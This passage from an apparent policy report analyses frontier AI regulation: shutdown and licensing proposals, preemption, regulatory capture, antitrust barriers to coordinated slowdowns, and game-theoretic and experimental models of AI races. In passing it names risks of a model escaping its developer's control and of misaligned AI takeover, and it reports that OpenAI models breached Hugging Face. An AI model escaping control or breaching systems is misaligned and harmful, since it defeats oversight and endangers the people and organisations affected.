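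Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He says the only federal bill the company has promoted is a draft it circulated in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrow blocking power in that draft and nothing resembling a speed limit. To use the power, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

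Anthropic's position may have changed in the weeks between the draft and the essay, or the essay may be more generous than the draft because an essay can't become law. Amodei promises to make passing the principles one of his top priorities. The company's response to the SAFE AI Act, which contains versions of several of the principles, will be better evidence of its position than either document.

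The proposals would fill different rungs of the ladder of oversight:

| Proposal | Strongest new power | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| California report | Order an immediate shutdown; cap the share of computing used for AI-run research | Block training or internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against dangerous models | Block a release; the July text also reached development |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse a licence | Block a release |
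| SAFE AI Act | Limit the growth of capabilities or the resources behind them | Block training or internal use |
| Amodei's principles | Make a company wait before a new model helps build the next | Block internal use for a time, and block a release |

None of them is law.

### Federal preemption and the missing statute

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, directly threatens frontier AI rules in the United States because almost all of them come from states. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order cannot repeal state laws, and California's SB 53 is still in force.

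The administration then asked Congress for a light federal law that would replace the state ones. The House's June draft included a section on "federalization" of state laws on model development. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project attacked it in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from imposing new substantive duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

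By December the trend had reversed. The revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, and Hashim and colleagues found that neither of its rivals would override stronger ones. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Industry groups still prefer a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair point about AI rules in general, but it applies little to frontier rules, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of very rich companies.

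A strong federal statute remains unlikely while Trump is president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks modest measures such as incident reporting could attract majorities that large, and that Congress could attach others to bills the president needs.

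Some people welcome the obstacle. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president with broad power to shut down models could use it against companies whose models say things the government dislikes. It calls for a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and a hearing before a judge. California's report only partly addresses this concern, because a company would have to obey first and argue in court afterwards. However, waiting for a trial would make the power much less useful in an emergency.

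### Whether states can act in time

With Congress slow and the president opposed, the argument that oversight is gaining ground depends heavily on the states. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) includes the clearest version, written by Shakeel Hashim. He takes seriously the possibility that AI could build its own successors as early as next summer. He thinks Congress is unlikely to legislate in time, though not certain to fail, and that the executive branch is fast but too capricious to rely on. He therefore bets on the states, above all California, where Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on the report's recommendations in January.

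Wiblin gives reasons to think California could succeed. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and the speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a top priority. Companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and California can to some extent regulate any company that does business there.

The timing is less encouraging. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect on the day the governor signed it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses, so a modest number of Democratic defections could defeat it or force concessions. A law passed in a special session would need only simple majorities and would take effect about three months after the session closed. If the session ended in March, that would be around the start of July, just as the period that worries Hashim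 begins. The state would then still have to hire staff and license evaluators, and there are too few evaluators to examine every developer in depth. Companies could also sue, arguing that the law violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or denies them due process.

Hashim's claim that states can move faster than Congress is persuasive, but a state would need an urgency measure or an early special session to move fast enough. The limit on self-improvement may be dropped in either case. When Becerra welcomed the report, he endorsed standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but did not mention the limit.

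## The case that regulation and competition are not opposites

The two previous cases assume that one force gains only when the other loses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects that assumption because he thinks competition can make companies more careful, as rivals copy each other's safety practices. If he is right, developers can become more careful without any new rule. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, also rejects the assumption, but because he thinks the leading AI companies want regulation to protect them from competition, which would mean that a new rule can benefit the companies it covers.

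### How a race to the top is supposed to work

The aim, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". His November essay explains the mechanism:

1. A company becomes known for some responsible practice.
2. Some job candidates choose the company because of it.
3. They tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to do this.
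4. Those companies don't want to lose more people, so they take up the practice.

Customers and journalists can apply the same pressure. Technical methods spread more directly, because a rival can read the published research and use it.

Recruiting matters a lot because good AI researchers are scarce. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic's support for regulation helps it hire and keep the best researchers, while a political fund backed by an OpenAI founder has alienated OpenAI's staff.

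Amodei says that once a few candidates have given the same reason for choosing Anthropic, other companies become interested "almost without fail". But he is describing his own company's influence, and he refers to the practice those candidates cite only as "X". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, likes the mechanism but suspects the signal is distorted. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X even if they chose the job for the salary, so rivals may overestimate how much X helps with hiring.

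### What companies have copied

Safety policies, in which developers set out how they will test models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks, have the longest record. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), several companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By March 2025, only twelve companies had done so. The early start fits Amodei's account, but after Seoul it is hard to tell which companies were copying a rival and which were keeping a public promise.

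A more recent example is the use of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman committed OpenAI to it within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). OpenAI can't have been reacting to lost recruits, because a day is too short for candidates to turn down jobs and explain why, but it might have been reacting to publicity.

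OpenAI also had its own reasons. Its models had breached Hugging Face in July. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* reports that, days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had published a policy statement calling for common requirements on testing and independent assessment. Most likely, the breach made OpenAI willing to give outsiders access, and Anthropic's example determined the form that access took. Amodei gives the breach as one of two reasons for his proposals.

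The copying is also incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to join a coordinated slowdown. He argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act safely on its own, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). His argument is close to Amodei's premise that the market rewards care, but the two disagree about whether the reward is large enough.

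### Whether leading by example speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that a race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's progress pushes rivals to build more powerful models as well as to copy its safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully.

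Settling the dispute would require knowing how fast and how carefully rivals would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe directly. Either way, a race to the top can improve care without doing much to slow development. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably, so practices that produce one can spread through the market, but few customers will pay a company for releasing its next model later. Amodei doesn't rely on a race to the top to slow development. Even for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted unilaterally, he wants governments to make other frontier companies follow.

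### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they regulate, for instance by keeping out smaller rivals. Sacks's version of the capture argument rests on fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argues Amodei's plan imposes costs that "big labs can absorb" but that don't work for the many small, custom models businesses now use. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.01% of its revenue on them, at October's rate, while a startup with $10 million in sales would spend all of its revenue.

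Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that new rules are easier for a company like Facebook to follow than for a small one just starting out, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

Sacks also questions the companies' motives for slowing down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his September post, in which he tells Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frighten them. He argues that caution is good business because they would face enormous product liability after a serious cyberattack and customers already punish unpredictable models. He also objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent.

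Townhall's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. According to The Decoder, Amodei prefers to cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they go into service. The board decided whether the country needed another airline on a route, while the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe. A licensing law for AI is much more likely to protect incumbents if officials can refuse a safe model from a new company.

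Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European arm, warns in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the leading AI companies form "a safety cartel". He thinks many of their worries about safety are sincere, but that they are also vulnerable to cheaper "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In the same article, Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the appeals for a slowdown suspicious, since Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies on price.

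Von Thun proposes nearly the opposite of what Sacks does. He wants public authorities to set the safety rules, and points to the duties in the EU's AI Act. He thinks the danger lies in who writes the rules, so the capture argument does not by itself favour fewer rules.

### Who the proposals cover

Most frontier proposals exempt small companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both financial thresholds would be exempt whatever the size of its model, and so would a large company's small custom models. As drafted, the proposal avoids most of Sacks's objection about fixed costs.

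The exemption has its own drawbacks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A future regulator could also lower the thresholds. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reports that a critic raised this objection to the FRONTIER Act when it appeared.

Von Thun's concern still applies despite the exemption, because some developers of open-weight models are large. Meta could easily pay for an audit, but no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. A law that requires either would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, even if lawmakers didn't intend it to. This burden alone doesn't prove capture, though, because the features that make an open-weight model hard to regulate also make its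 misuse hard to control.

### Telling a self-serving rule from a costly one

Companies' motives are hard to observe, and a company can sincerely support a rule that also benefits it. The text of a proposal offers better evidence:

- **Who pays.** A flat cost on every developer favours large ones. A threshold for small companies, or a penalty that grows with revenue, reduces that advantage.
- **What the author would have to change.** A company gives up little by supporting a duty to do what it already does. A rule that could delay its own next model is costly.
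- **What happens to liability.** Audits cost roughly the same however much harm a product does, as Townhall points out, while liability grows with the harm. A company that offers audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits is probably getting a good deal.
- **Which other rules disappear.** A weak federal law can be valuable to a company if it overrides stricter state laws.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated this autumn is a good test because it shows, in legal language, what the company asked Congress for. A version reached the press in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described it as a translation of Anthropic's policy framework that does not include everything the company would like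 to see in law.

The costs in Anthropic's published policy do not look like a barrier to startups. Besides the exemptions, Anthropic proposes civil penalties that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The draft would also preserve state common law, under which victims can sue. That counts against Sacks's claim that the companies want an approval process to replace product liability. In his November essay, Amodei goes further, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits.

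The draft looks worse on the other two signs. The leading developers already test their models before release, often with outside help, so a duty to test would change little for Anthropic. The court-ordered blocking power would constrain developers, but only narrowly, and the draft had no speed limit. Cimino said this was because some of the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to have become policy language.

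The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. After criticism, Cimino promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, because the proposed federal standard was not strong and a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept.

So the draft was self-serving in a different way from the one Sacks describes. His argument implies that leading companies will ask for heavy rules that small rivals can't bear. Anthropic asked for fairly light rules on large developers, and some of them would have replaced state rules that might have become heavier. Its frontier competitors would have benefited too.

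### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Each company can slow down alone, at the risk of losing its lead, but if the two agree to slow down, they may violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains how a court would examine such a deal. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. These include price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. The law firm thinks a joint promise to slow the growth of capability could fall into this category, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. If the limit is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court instead applies the "rule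 of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

The rule of reason may not help much either, because safety is not obviously a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, says this precedent arguably prevents agencies and courts from excusing lost competition for the sake of another social good.

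Much safety cooperation carries little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it to the sharing of technical information about cyberattacks, which federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the sharing properly. Developers can probably share information about incidents, model weaknesses and defensive techniques on the same basis. The risk is greater when they discuss release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation.

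Joint safety projects can also shut competitors out. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave only member organisations access to its Mythos model, to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral cites an argument that this could violate the Sherman Act. Companies had little official help in judging such risks, because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It took comments on new guidelines until May 2026 but then did not issue any.

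### The waiver Amodei asked for

In a September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

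The waiver's scope would depend on what the companies want to discuss. Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of AI progress, and Holland & Knight says companies might agree to restrict the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

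Officials were skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient, but offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Their predecessors under President Biden, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also opposed an exemption.

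The industry was split. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to discuss it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey rejected a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Companies can get guidance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But guidance binds only the agency that issues it. According to Mondaq, private parties could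 still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive.

These answers are convincing for safety conversations but much less so for a joint slowdown, which Ferguson and Kanter seem to regard as the kind of deal antitrust law exists to prevent. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has suggested, they could end up in court. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring the wait, because companies that each obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts reached a similar conclusion, opposing an exemption and recommending regulation in advance instead.

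## What formal models say about when rivals slow down

Antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on a slowdown, and no American law requires one. Developers might still slow down if each decides that it would gain from a slower pace as long as its rivals go slower too. Economists and game theorists have built models of AI races to find out when that would happen. The modeller specifies the players, their options and what each gains, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If racing is the only equilibrium, self-restraint won't last. If a slow pace is also an equilibrium, companies could in principle keep to it without a common rule limiting them all.

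### How many teams there are, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that picked 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other.

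The danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. Suppose that the teams are so hostile that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and that capability ranges from 0 to 2. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
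| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because skimping on safety hurts a team only if it wins. With five teams, each one wins less often, so skimping is less likely to hurt it. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than safety for winning. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

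Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They call the danger that knowledge adds "the curse of too much information". A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. On balance, the close races do more harm than the wide leads prevent.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model and classifies it as a static game. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others' choices, so no team can reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one.

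### The hurdle for one more month of delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much a month of delay would have to improve safety before a racing company accepted it. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides what share of its computing power to devote to research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize and each company also keeps a smaller sum. Finishing earlier than the others improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

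Delay is useful in this model because safety research continues in the meantime and makes later AI models less dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A V of 1 percent means the hazard falls by 0.01. For small risks, the cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe, but the two diverge as risks grow. A hazard of 1.39, for example, corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

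A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- N is the number of companies, here three;
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a company values a gain that comes a month later, here 0.25 percent;
- κ (kappa) is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of the prize, here 0.075 per month, so that a head start of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5;
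- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the companies together stand to gain, here one half.

If one company alone waits a month, its gains come later, which lowers their value by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent. Because the prize is worth three times the sum that each company keeps in any case, this lowers the company's expected gain by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. In return, the company's own models become safer, but they account for only a third of the industry's hazard, so the company's benefit is V divided by three. It breaks even when V is three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. In the formula, Nr accounts for 0.75 percentage points of that, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

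Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, so each keeps the same odds of winning the prize and the hazard falls by the full V. They lose only through the discount rate, so they would jointly accept any month of delay worth at least 0.25 percent. The threshold for a company acting alone is 33 times higher.

All three companies would therefore welcome a month of delay worth, say, 3 percent if it bound everyone, but none would delay alone. So a developer can sincerely call for an industry-wide slowdown and still race.

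The hurdle also rises with the number of companies, from 5.0 percent a month for two to 10.6 percent for four. Two companies put 11 percent of their computing into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four companies put in 95 percent, which is all that safety work leaves free, and face an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that a new company does not add to the industry's hazard. If each company instead adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as companies join, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises in every case from one company to five. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' main result.

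Gan got the 8.3 percent by assuming that racing companies put half their computing into research, then choosing the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. If they do and the other assumptions hold, the prize must account for the rest of the hurdle, because impatience and the habit of ignoring harm to rivals together account for only 0.75 percent.

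### One company's restraint, and safety without a speed limit

The same model gives the chance of catastrophe under different kinds of restraint:

| Scenario | Share of computing used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of a common rule, two keep racing | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, but spend 25% of computing on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 53.6% |
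| Common rule that may cost at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

When one company slows down alone, the risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule with no limit on delay. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained company's own AI models, which become much safer. Its rivals slow only a little, and if the prize were smaller, they might even speed up in response to a modest slowdown. In the formal model, the restrained company would finish about four years after the others and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

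Spending more on safety also lowers the risk, but the companies offset part of the reduction by racing faster, because each extra month of delay prevents less harm once development is safer. The same happens if safety research becomes more productive. In the cases where Gan makes it more productive than in the baseline, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

Gan applies these results to the White House accord of September 2026, which commits six companies to controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, even if it became law without a speed limit. It could still make the race less dangerous if audits led companies to put more computing into safety. However, the reduction from 75 to 53.6 percent assumes that 25 percent of computing goes to safety, five times the share the model starts from, and the accord requires no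 particular share. The reduction therefore probably overstates what the accord could achieve this way. Audits might also help by catching a dangerous system before a company uses it, which the model does not cover.

The bottom two rows of the table matter for anyone drafting a rule. Reducing the risk to 6 percent requires companies to nearly stop capability research and take 69 months to get through a period that would otherwise last 18. A rule that delays companies by at most a year leaves the risk at 47 percent. That is lower than with one company's restraint or the extra safety spending, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

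### How much rests on the assumed 75 percent

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed is an input to the model. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The lower end is 25 percent, the probability a group of forecasters gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

With 25 percent, racing is still more dangerous than a common rule, but by much less. A racing company accepts a month of delay if it is worth at least 1.7 percent. That threshold is about seven times the one under a common rule, instead of 33 times. The common rule reduces the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

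The lower figure also makes the prize a smaller part of why racing companies go too fast. The other part is that each company ignores the harm its speed does to the others. Each cause makes the other worse, so the share explained by the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap in risk in the high case and 44 percent in the low case. A policy aimed only at the prize, such as a rule that spread commercial rewards more evenly, would do less good if the true risk is low.

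If the probability is below about 12 percent, the explanation fails, because delay adds so little safety that companies would put more than half their computing into research even without a prize. Probabilities that low are plausible, since surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. Gan replies that the model's figure should be higher than such estimates, because the model assumes that rapid development at full speed does occur. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be.

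If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, companies in the model never settle on a research share of one half, however strong the contest. The model also ignores revenue from customers during the race. Including it could push the result either way, because serving customers takes computing away from research, but newer models attract more customers. The model's common rule serves the companies' joint interest and leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, so a government that counted those losses would probably want an even slower pace.

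The most important simplification is that each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't speed up or slow down when a rival does.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) drops that simplification. In its model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to the maximum, and each can see the other's progress. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises.

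A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at a given time. It rises at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk while both companies are at or below it. Once either is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. The companies can race at top speed, or they can pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

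Which pattern is stable depends on three quantities besides the danger. Call the threshold's speed g, as a fraction of top speed. Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a company's own capability raises its profit, and β (beta) the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.** The companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster. Neither has a reason to hold back.
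- **Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.** Each company prefers pacing if its rival paces, and racing if its rival races.
- **Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable.** Racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold moves at half of top speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is set at 0.9, in the middle region. Two companies that start level would each earn 0.40 from pacing together permanently and 0.34 from racing, so both would rather pace. But a company slightly ahead would earn 0.3396 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing and 0.3448 if it raced at once, so it races. The units are arbitrary, and Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate which region today's developers are in.

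Each company keeps pacing because of how it expects the other to respond if it speeds up. In one version, both pace until either speeds up, and then both race forever. A company that speeds up gains a lead but loses the safe future it would otherwise have had. This arrangement needs no contract or regulator, but each company has to believe that the other is following the same strategy.

Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. But in the version where danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. The rent that developers already owe for chips probably makes them less patient, because a company that needs new revenue soon gives less weight to a disaster some years away.

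In this model, self-restraint is easier to begin early. If the companies are already far above the threshold, even those following the pacing pattern keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

### Why the two models disagree about self-restraint

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can sometimes restrain themselves. The difference comes mostly from whether companies can respond to each other's choices. In Gan's model, a company that breaks the promise gets ahead, and its rivals cannot change course. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond at once, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. Gan's paper lists dynamic strategies and visible leads among the features that could change its results.

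Real developers do respond to each other, sometimes within a day, as OpenAI did when it committed to embedded evaluators after Anthropic's announcement. The companies in Gan's model are therefore too passive, and the claim that a pledge cannot hold is too strong as a general result. But OpenAI's commitment was public, and the speed of a training run is much harder for a rival to see.

Fudenberg and Koh's model makes restraint easier in other ways. It has only two companies, while several real ones are closely matched, and any one of them could break a pattern the others were keeping. The companies in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. As Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield object to Amodei's plan, nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous an AI model will become. Two companies that place the threshold differently could each think it was pacing and the other was cheating.

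In both models, a company slows down only to avoid its own losses. The risk of an accident that would kill many people but leave the developers in business would give it no reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also took into account losses to everyone else, which is what liability law tries to make them do. The result also depends on how much danger the companies see. Executives who think the risk is small will race, whatever the true risk is.

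### Hidden models and the value of openness

Because developers use new models in-house before releasing them, rivals see a company's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead for as long as the delay lasts. If safety advances at half of top speed, a six-month delay gives the company a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Its rival will race after finding out but can't erase the lead, and the cheater earns extra profits from that lead until a disaster strikes.

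Companies gain more from cheating when the delay is longer. If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay is. Pacing survives any delay if the danger is high enough, and in between, companies will pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators, such as METR, that track a company's internal research and could shorten or remove the delay. Companies might even gain by committing to reveal their progress, since that would make their restraint believable.

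This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other, but the two models allow different uses of that knowledge. In the older model, a team chooses its safety level only once, so it can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting safety. In the newer one, a company can see that its rival is keeping to the slow pace and respond if it stops. Knowledge helps when companies have a pattern of restraint to protect and time to react, but it hurts in a final sprint, when they have neither. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

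To sustain pacing, a company mainly needs to know whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace, not how large the rival's lead is or which methods it is using. An evaluator might be able to report only whether each developer has done so. This would support restraint while giving a close competitor less reason to speed up than a fuller report would.

Gan considers a much stronger kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes all its findings about capability. No company can then get ahead of the others, so they no longer compete for the prize. Each company's research also moves all of them forward together, so each company takes into account all the danger its research adds. In the model, this sharing slows companies to the same pace as a common rule would.

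Actual open releases fall well short of this. A company that releases an AI model after a delay has a head start until then, and it usually keeps some of its research private. The formal model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without slowing down themselves. So the result mainly shows how much of the pressure comes from the chance to get ahead, not that releasing more open-weight models would slow the race.

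### People playing a race game

Companies in these models calculate perfectly, unlike real decision-makers. To see how people behave in a race, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. The game is adapted from a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development in every round and share the market in proportion to their speed.

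Each participant played a company and faced one rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

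A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end of the game and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Each player had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe if the other chose Safe. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the race with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. If both always chose Unsafe and the maximum risk was 90 percent, each could expect about 7.

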